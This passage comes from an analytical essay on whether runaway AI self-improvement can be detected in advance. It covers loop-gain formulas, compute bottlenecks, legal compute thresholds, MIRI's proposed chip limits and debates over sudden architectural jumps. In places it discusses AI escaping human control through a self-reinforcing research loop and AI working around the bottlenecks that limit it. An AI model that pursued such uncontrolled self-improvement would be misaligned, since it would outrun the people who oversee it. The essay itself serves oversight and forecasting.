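Once AI does all the research and E is proportional to A, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort, so s × e is 1 and G equals r. In practice, G and r don't match exactly, because Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as part of research effort, while Chan and colleagues count only labour. An estimate of r based on one definition needs adjusting before it is used in a formula based on the other.

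In a hypothetical company where the return to research is 1.2, s is 0.25 and e is 2, G is 0.6 and progress cannot sustain its own acceleration. If the company reorganises its work so that better AI counts for twice as much, s rises to 0.5 and G to 1.2. Reorganising alone has taken the company across the threshold, with no new chips and no change in how easy ideas are to find.

Cunningham and colleagues show where such a rise in s could come from. In a simple version of their model, s depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. A company that spends almost nothing on running AI gains little when the AI gets better at research. That share can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The growth probably started from a very low level, and Cunningham and colleagues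 think AI's share of research spending is still small. But it is a reason not to treat G as a fixed property of the technology, since G also depends on how a company chooses to work.

### Why progress should speed up before the threshold

The neutron level in Chicago was already rising before k reached 1. If G behaves like k, AI progress should also speed up before the threshold. This result follows from Cunningham and colleagues' growth equations, though they do not state it.

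Let x be the yearly growth in research effort that comes from outside the loop. It includes new staff and more chips, along with any extra capability that comes from larger training runs. Let g be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Better methods make AI more capable, and this adds s × e × g to the growth in research effort, which is then x + (s × e × g) in total. If the pace is steady, g is the return to research times that total:

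g = (λ/β) × (x + s × e × g)

Moving the terms with g to one side gives

g = (λ/β) × x / (1−G)

Without AI's contribution, G would be 0 and g would be (λ/β) × x. The loop therefore multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1−G), the same formula as for the neutrons. If people and hardware alone would double efficiency every twelve months, it would double every six months with a G of 0.5, about every five weeks with 0.9, and in under four days with 0.99.

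So the neutron level corresponds to the pace of progress, not to how capable AI is. Under this formula, the pace would rise dramatically well before G reached 1.

That should make the threshold easier to anticipate, but the formula holds only if inputs grow steadily. If hiring and chip purchases started growing half as fast while G rose from 0 to 0.5, the pace would stay the same. An observer would conclude that nothing had happened, although the company was halfway to the threshold. Conversely, a surge in spending could raise the pace and make the company seem closer to the threshold even if G had not changed.

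The pace also takes time to respond. Before it has settled, the same equations make the growth rate itself change at a rate of

λ × x − β × (1−G) × g

While G is below 1, the second part of this slows the change down, so g cannot rise faster than λ × x. If λ is 1 and outside inputs triple research effort every year, roughly the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the pace of progress can at most triple in a year. Suppose G jumped from 0.5 to 0.99 within a few months. The formula for a steady pace gives a 50-fold speed-up, but the pace would at most triple in the first year, and G could pass 1 before observers saw the rest of the speed-up. A fast rise in G might therefore give very little warning, though a slow one would give the kind of warning that the pile gave.

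An observer could in principle use the reactor's inverse plot for AI. The rate at which efficiency would have improved without AI's help, divided by the actual rate, gives 1−G. Extending a line through several years of readings would give an estimate of when 1−G reaches zero. However, the rate without AI's help is hard to measure. In a reactor, fresh neutrons arrive at a steady rate whatever k is, but no leading company runs a second research department without AI for comparison.

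### Generation time

A cascade begins once G passes 1. Ord starts from the same kind of equation and asks how far the cascade could go. He also uses the letter r, but defines it differently, as the exponent 1+λ−β. The earlier example, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, has an r of 1.3 in his notation and 1.6 in that of Chan and colleagues. The two are easy to confuse because both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

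If each doubling takes 81% as long as the last, as in that example, an endless series of doublings takes only about 5.3 times as long as the first one. On a graph, the curve climbs toward a vertical line at a particular date, called a vertical asymptote. Economists' models produce one whenever Ord's r is above 1.

Ord shows that this is partly a result of the kind of equation that economists use. He considers instead

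dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the tenth doubling takes roughly a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth roughly a hundredth as long. Times that shrink this slowly add up without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord suggests how AI research could work like this. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each gets slightly more done when there are more colleagues to learn from, total output might grow as A log A. He admits that a small change to the equation would take it out of this narrow range.

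Ord's second reason for doubting an asymptote is more convincing. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but companies improve AI in steps, and each step takes time. A better training method doesn't help research until someone has trained a model with it. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume goes up in steps.

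The generation time is the length of one step in the loop. If it never falls below three months, at most four steps fit into a year. Each step can improve AI enormously, but four finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, so there is no vertical asymptote, even if every new model squares the capability of the last.

An asymptote therefore needs generation times that shrink towards zero. Ord illustrates this with computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI systems design faster chips and then run on them. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and after four years they have completed infinitely many. Ord proves that if infinitely many steps fit into a limited time, even adding 1 to A at each step is enough to reach infinity. If they don't fit, no improvement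 per step is large enough to reach infinity in that time.

He thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink like this. Some loops in AI development are already fast, and an agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But he expects such changes to stop helping soon if the model stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore expects that in an explosion, progress would speed up as AI replaced slower human work, settle at a much faster exponential rate when the generation time could fall no further, and finally level off.

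As Ord points out, research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the growth curve kept its shape and had no asymptote. People in charge of an alarm can therefore mostly ignore whether growth would become infinite. They should care a great deal about generation time, because it limits how quickly one improvement can lead to the next. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for their main training runs and for the later training in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

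In AI, the counterpart to delayed neutrons might be the slower loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe alongside the software loop. For example, a company can sell access to a better model and spend the revenue on chips for training the next one. These loops add to the total feedback, so they could push it above the threshold even if the software loop were too weak alone. The acceleration would then have to wait for new hardware, as the pile had to wait for its delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky compares an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly to a reactor whose chain reaction doesn't need the delayed neutrons. It would therefore matter a lot for a fire alarm whether total feedback had passed the threshold through software alone or with the help of new hardware.

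### Where the comparison fails

Fermi could count neutrons, but researchers have no agreed way to count improvements in AI. Chan and colleagues want A to include both doing the same tasks with less compute and doing tasks that no earlier system could do. They are frustrated that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Most models measure only efficiency, which avoids the problem. Ord objects that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than an explosion in intelligence.

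The choice of unit can decide whether progress seems to be accelerating. Chess programs improve at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players. But each extra Elo point multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so those odds grow exponentially. Ord notes that neither description is more correct. Someone watching for a cascade would face the same choice with every score for general capability. The loop gain partly avoids this problem, because changing the capability scale changes s and e in opposite directions and leaves their product unchanged. Calculating the loop gain still requires a sound measure of efficiency, and efficiency leaves out any new abilities that did not come from saving compute.

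The pile worked the same way at layer 57 as at layer 20, but the links in the AI loop can weaken or strengthen as the loop runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of model training than at others, and they show that this could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Progress would be very fast for a while, but total compute would only fall from 100 units to 50.5, and nearly all of what remained would be in the step that AI cannot improve. G would be high during the spurt and low after it, so to an observer at the time, the spurt would look just like the start of lasting acceleration.

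The loop can run even if AI gets better only at AI research, which consists largely of work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one across all useful abilities. Even with a correct measurement of G, we could therefore know little about whether AI was about to transform medicine or warfare.

Unlike uranium, people and AI systems also react to obstacles. Yudkowsky remarks that a pile of bricks won't try to push the cadmium rod back out. A company short of compute for experiments will look for methods that need fewer experiments, and capable AI might help it find them. A bottleneck that keeps G below 1 today is therefore weaker protection than a rod of known strength.

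Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out that growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. A loop gain above 1 is only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, since the gain may fall again. This matters less for an alarm than Ord's wording might suggest, because a cascade that lasted only a year could still be dangerous, and people would need a measurement of G over that year.

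Understanding a mechanism well does not rule out surprises either. In the Castle Bravo test, the designers of a hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of the lithium in its fuel would do nothing. They were wrong, and the explosion was three times as large as they expected. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood his pile, and that scientists should be more worried if they cannot agree where a dangerous threshold lies. This is a good argument for caution, but it assumes that AI can reach such a threshold. Fermi knew from physics that enough uranium would take k past 1, but if ideas in AI get harder to find fast enough, no amount of automation will take G past 1.

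The most serious difference may be the lack of precision. Fermi could control k to the fourth decimal place, which mattered because his pile ran at k = 1.0006. G is the product of three numbers that researchers know only roughly. If the best estimate is 0.8 and each number could be 20% too high or too low, the true value could be from about 0.4 to 1.4. At the bottom of that range, AI would be speeding up progress by about two thirds, and at the top, the company would already be in a cascade.

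## Can anyone say in advance how much compute would be enough?

A government can count chips much more easily than it can measure a loop gain, so an alarm triggered by a fixed amount of compute would be convenient. Anthropic says full self-improvement depends on "enough compute", but the phrase doesn't specify an amount.

To name an amount in advance, someone would need to know how much compute it takes to run AI that does one researcher's work, how many such researchers a cascade requires, and how much compute their experiments use. There are rough estimates of the compute needed to run the AI, but economists disagree about the experiments. The standard model of the self-improvement loop has no minimum number of researchers. In that model, doubling the compute doubles the AI workforce and makes progress faster from the start, but whether progress keeps speeding up depends only on r, the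 returns to research effort.

The model applies only once AI does all the research, so one sensible benchmark is the compute needed to match the human workforce. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

### Running the researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming a day's research takes 500,000 tokens. By that estimate, 10,000 AI researchers would use only about 1/2,000 of OpenAI's capacity, or between 1/200 and 1/20,000 with the margin of error, not counting the compute for their experiments.

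Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. On that basis, the 10,000 researchers would need between 24 and 2,400 chips. Twenty-four chips would fill a few racks, and 2,400 would cost tens of millions of dollars.

Other methods widen the range further. Epoch AI started from about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted them into work in two ways. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's capacity worth 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method divides the available compute by a guess at the computing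 power of a human brain, and gives about 100,000. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures put the gap at about 70.)

More recent spending suggests that a day of AI research takes far more than 500,000 tokens. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, 500,000 tokens would cost $5. According to OpenAI, by August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That comes to nearly $200 per agent-day, about 40 times as much. The comparison is crude, because it combines a median with an average, newer models have different prices, and eight hours of an agent's time may not equal a researcher's day. If it is roughly right, OpenAI's 2025 machines could have run 500,000 automated researchers instead of 20 million, and running 10,000 would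 still have taken only 2% of capacity.

All these estimates are based on today's AI, which cannot do the whole job. AI with expert ability might need more compute to run. If it had to reason a hundred times as long about each problem, it would need a hundred times as many chips.

More copies of an AI also don't help with work that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology: AI gets more research done per unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks in the model are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A company could have millions of AI programmers and still have to wait for a few people to decide what to test. A count of "researcher-equivalents" leaves out this limit because it treats partial help as if it added up to complete researchers.

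### The compute that experiments use

Running AI researchers would probably take less compute than running their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. These are guesses about a future company, but present spending also goes mostly to exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

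If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the chips stayed the same, each researcher would have less compute for experiments. Whether this would stop a cascade depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, a company will use twice as much compute per employee. If σ is 0, it will use the same amount, because it needs employees and compute in fixed proportions.

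*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives what σ implies for a company with fixed hardware and AI that can do everything its researchers do.

| σ | Can labour replace compute? | When progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Yes | If r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Partly | If r times labour's share of research effort is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Only to a limited extent | Only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve |

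With an r of 1.6, the middle case needs labour to account for more than 62.5% of research effort. The bottom case is much harsher. If σ is 0.5 and a company starts with equal, balanced amounts of labour and compute, even unlimited extra AI researchers could only double its research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI. But their conditions are for growth that keeps accelerating. With σ below 1, a cascade could still begin and run until the shortage of compute stopped it, which might be long enough to be dangerous.

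To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper, and the companies increased their use of it by more than they would have if σ were 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee would rise sixfold. On this estimate, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, and a cascade on fixed hardware looks possible.

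Their other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must be near the size of the leading models, or at least a fixed fraction of that size. Such experiments became more expensive between 2014 and 2024, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments. Better methods do not help either, because they improve the experiments and the leading models in the same proportion.

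The two answers are opposite because they assume different things about what an experiment is for. If a test on a small model shows what will work in a large one, a company can do more with the chips it has. If it doesn't, tests have to get larger as the models do. Chan and colleagues find evidence on both sides. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, but they may learn little from them about methods that matter at the largest scales. AI might also get better at designing small experiments that predict large ones, which would gradually ease the bottleneck.

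Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they used a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimates can't show whether a company cut back on them as they became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Denain and Wu's figures also suggest a very different ratio, with OpenAI spending about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final training. The error would matter little if the ratio were off by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

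The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar even though it is below the critical value of 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Adjusting for the size of the leading models moved σ from 2.58 to about zero, but the adjustment should have made little difference if raw compute were the right measure.

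Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest better experiments. A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, it could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

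Evidence from inside the companies is growing, but outsiders see little of it. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff who worked at Anthropic between August and October 2026 found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR changed its mind several times during the work and was not confident in the conclusion. It also studied a company that keeps buying chips, so even a correct finding would not show how far progress could go on a fixed number of them.

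METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Companies may therefore learn how much compute is enough before anyone else can check.

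### Why any number would expire

Even a correct figure would soon be out of date, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Published estimates include a tripling every year, which would cut the compute needed for the same capability to 1/27 after three years, and a tenfold rise every year, which would cut it to 1/1,000. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the estimates in the table, and Chan and colleagues use the one based on a doubling every 4.5 months.

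| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5× | 1/3.4 |
| Initial training at the largest scale | 2.5× | 1/16 |
| Initial training, an estimate from 2024 | 3× | 1/27 |
| All stages of development, an estimate from 2025 | 3.5× | 1/43 |
| Training efficiency, doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3× | 1/256 |
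| All stages of development, an estimate from 2026 | 10× | 1/1,000 |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Initial training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is only one stage of development, so estimates that also cover later training should be higher. Some methods also help large models more than small ones. But 3.5 and 10 are both estimates for all stages, and compounded over three years, they differ by a factor of more than 20. One reason is that companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so researchers have to guess the figure that efficiency calculations start from.

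Running AI is also getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Part of that drop comes from better hardware rather than software progress. Still, a limit based on the chips needed to run 10,000 AI researchers could become obsolete even sooner than one based on training.

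The figures are averages over years when people did most of the research. A stronger self-improvement loop would make any limit outdated sooner, just as the limit became important. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, a yearly gain of 3× would become 9×, and three years of gains would reduce the compute needed to 1/729 instead of 1/27.

### What legal thresholds are for

Several laws already contain compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for the models they cover at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order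 on AI also required reporting above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds serve as filters, not as estimates of where a cascade would begin. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. Training compute also correlates roughly with cost and capability, so a threshold can single out a few wealthy companies and exempt everyone else from the requirements. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk.

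Legal compute thresholds would be poor estimates of how much compute is enough, since they count the operations that go into one model. They leave out most of the experiments behind the model and all the compute that later runs it as a researcher. Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean the final training run alone. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI was already using about 10²⁵ operations a day, as many as the European threshold, just to run its models and not to train them. A company could therefore go from running a few AI researchers to running a million without its latest model crossing any legal threshold. Chan and colleagues make the related complaint that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

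Restricting one kind of work can also shift compute to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, for security reasons. In the following week, the compute used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but similar work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover where compute goes when a new control frees it. Preventing a cascade by limiting compute would probably require limiting the chips themselves.

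### Much lower limits

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest such a limit in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where nobody would be allowed more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published a draft international agreement with a similar limit. It would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations in total, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model.

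A 16-chip cluster running at 40% of its top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who stayed small enough to avoid the draft's monitoring would therefore need years to complete a training run large enough to break its ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the limit should be low because nobody can calculate the fatal number of chips. They do not claim to know that nine are dangerous. They believe everyone could die if the limit is too high, whereas people would lose some benefits of AI if it is too low. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or who expects AI to save many lives soon, could accept the same uncertainty and choose a much higher limit.

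Even a limit of hundreds of chips would not clearly rule out a large AI workforce. Sixteen H100s are 1/30,000 of what OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that they could run about 230 digital workers, and the top of its range is 10,000. In Chan and colleagues' most optimistic estimate, as few as 24 chips could run 10,000 AI researchers. Those workers would need someone to have trained an expert-level model already, and they would have almost no compute left for experiments.

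The margin would also shrink as AI becomes more efficient. If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, it would fit under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ in about four years if efficiency triples each year, and in two years if it increases tenfold each year. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI, and MIRI's draft bans certain kinds of research outright. MIRI warns that new methods could weaken the agreement.

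The most obvious objection is how much would be lost. Epoch AI reports that global spending on AI infrastructure is approaching a trillion dollars a year, and much of that investment rests on the assumption that companies can keep training larger models. MIRI's draft would still let people use existing AI, but they would lose the drugs, materials and other advances that better models might bring. The limit would also affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Eight chips is a standard size for a single AI server, so a university laboratory with two such servers could need international monitoring.

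Enforcing the limit would be harder still. Large data centres are easy to spot, but 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Anyone can rent that many for $600 to $1,150 a day, at the prices Denain and Wu assume for similar chips. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could not just watch a few companies. They would also have to trace chips that others had already bought and check that small clusters were not secretly working together. Policing research would be even more intrusive, because people can send each other an idea for a better training method in an email.

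An agreement would also have to bind countries that distrust each other. MIRI's draft calls for a coalition led by the United States and China, but concedes that the political will does not yet exist. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that states might have to destroy an illegal data centre by force, which could start a war. Chan and colleagues raise a domestic risk, that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favoured.

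How much of this burden is necessary depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, which is disputed. If they do, governments could prevent a lasting software cascade by limiting the compute for experiments, and could set the limit far above 16 chips. If small experiments are enough, even a very strict limit might only delay a cascade. A government deciding today would have to choose between estimates of 2.58 and roughly zero, from 27 observations that end in 2024.

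## Could a new architecture cross the threshold without warning?

Estimates of how much compute is enough assume that AI will keep working roughly as it does now. Almost all leading models are large language models (LLMs), and most of these use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. An architecture is a neural network's basic design, which determines how information moves through it. If someone found a much better architecture, a compute limit that had seemed safe could suddenly be far too high. Years of measurements on transformers might then reveal little about a self-improvement loop that used the new design.

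### A missing idea, or a weaker version first

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether such a discovery would take the world by surprise. Yudkowsky thought a small team with modest computers might need only a few more ideas to build a machine that could improve its own design and go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks. His best evidence was human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar, yet only humans build rockets, so a small change in design can apparently make an enormous difference.

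Hanson replied that innovation usually consists of many small improvements, which firms copy and sell to one another, so no single project gets far ahead. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this now looks less likely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But Hanson's argument about small improvements does not depend on uploaded brains, and others have since made it without them.

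Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, and that version would already transform the world. As a test, he suggests that if takeoff is slow in his sense, the world economy will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He answers the point about chimpanzees by noting that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so a large gain in that ability could easily have gone unrealized. AI developers are looking for such gains. This is a good reply as long as developers know where to look.

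Even gradual progress could be frighteningly fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Outsiders might not see the progress as gradual, because they see only the models that companies release. Ord warns that self-improvement could make the jump between releases so large that society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate systems.

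### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) defends a view close to Yudkowsky's. He thinks LLMs lack an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million units with roughly the same structure. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, but people with that design invented farming, computers and spaceflight, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody understands.

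Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI with such an algorithm. That is about a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. He also guesses that once the new approach had done anything impressive, people would need at most 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. A team of 30 could finish in a year. Tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware, so governments would learn little by watching large data centres.

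He doesn't think the jump requires recursive self-improvement. If people can do the remaining work themselves in a few months, AI's contribution to AI research could stay low until the jump, and tracking the loop gain would give no warning.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist without anyone having found it, though he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. He lists some ideas that could have come years earlier and didn't, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, and notes that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work almost perfectly soon after someone found it.

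A reader named Ryan addresses this second point in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have an inefficient version of the same algorithm that needs a large cluster. He expects that version to automate big parts of AI research more than a year earlier. Developers could also combine it with LLMs, which would smooth the transition further.

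Byrnes compared his new approach to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from scratch and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. Ryan estimates that this step would require 30 to 300 times as much compute. That could take years if developers had to wait for new chips. But Ryan admits that they could move much faster if data centres built for LLMs already existed, as they now do.

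Another commenter points out that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm must also work. Someone else replies with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that all ran, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that partial versions would exist but doubts that they would do anything LLMs cannot already do, so he expects that nobody would be impressed. If he is right, better LLMs make a rival approach harder to notice, because it has to advance further before it stands out.

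Experience with other architectures offers some evidence against a jump. A reader in the same discussion notes that several rivals to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, perform about as well as it does but not much better. He infers that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The reply was that the bottleneck might lie in the general approach they share, which Byrnes expects someone to replace. So these results are a reason to doubt that the next variation on today's networks will cause a shock, but they are weak evidence about a really different algorithm.

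However, according to a commenter in the same discussion, a training run with roughly as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 in 2030. Many more groups can therefore afford to test a brain-like algorithm at full size. The commenter did not think this alone should put anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

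Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses and doesn't defend his compute estimate in the essay. The scenario seems much less likely than a continuation of present methods. But almost every proposed alarm would fail in it, so even a small probability is a reason not to rely on chip counts and trend lines alone.

### How often technologies jump

Grace's group, AI Impacts, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its 2020 summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, covers 37 trends, such as the span of bridges, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives relative to their weight. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. They called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress, and robust if it did not depend on a debatable reading of the earlier trend.

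Ten events met both conditions. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons, which equalled thousands of years of earlier progress in explosives. About a third of the trends contained at least one such event. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested that they contained a jump.

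Some of the jumps also occurred on measures that hardly anyone was trying to improve. The Paris Gun of 1918 set a record for the altitude of a man-made object, but the German army built it to shell Paris. This supports Christiano, since thousands of people are trying to improve AI and have probably taken most of the easy gains they can see. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for Byrnes, because governments had always wanted stronger explosives and a new physical principle still produced a huge jump. But turning that principle into a bomb took a vast industrial project, so even this precedent differs greatly from a machine in a basement.

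### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected many cases, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the earlier scores. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues responded with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the supposed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly right answers.

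Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number, and each digit has the same independent chance of being correct.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole number is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Scoring answers digit by digit would show steady progress, while scoring whole numbers would show almost none and then a leap. The leap is real for anyone who needs the whole number to be right. A research project also has many steps, and one bad mistake can ruin it, so AI could become useful for whole projects quite abruptly while its reliability at each step rose smoothly. Measuring that reliability would give a warning that counting finished projects would not.

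Predicting such abilities before training remains difficult. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published attempts to use smaller models' results to predict how well larger models would do at particular tasks. Performance followed a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the pattern.

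Scores on one benchmark rose so steeply in 2026 that they could easily have set off an alarm. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best score by a leading model was 0.50% in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. Over the same months, the ECI rose at about its usual rate.

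Whether progress on ARC-AGI-3 sped up after July depends on the scale used. In percentage points, the score rose by about 7 a month until July and 24 a month afterwards, so progress seems to have more than tripled in speed. In odds, where a score of 50% is 1 and a score of 75% is 3, it roughly tripled every month in both periods, with no acceleration. Three scores from two companies are too few to show which description is better.

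The result also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Anyone who compared the 99.9% with the July score would have overestimated how much the model had improved, because part of the difference came from the change of harness.

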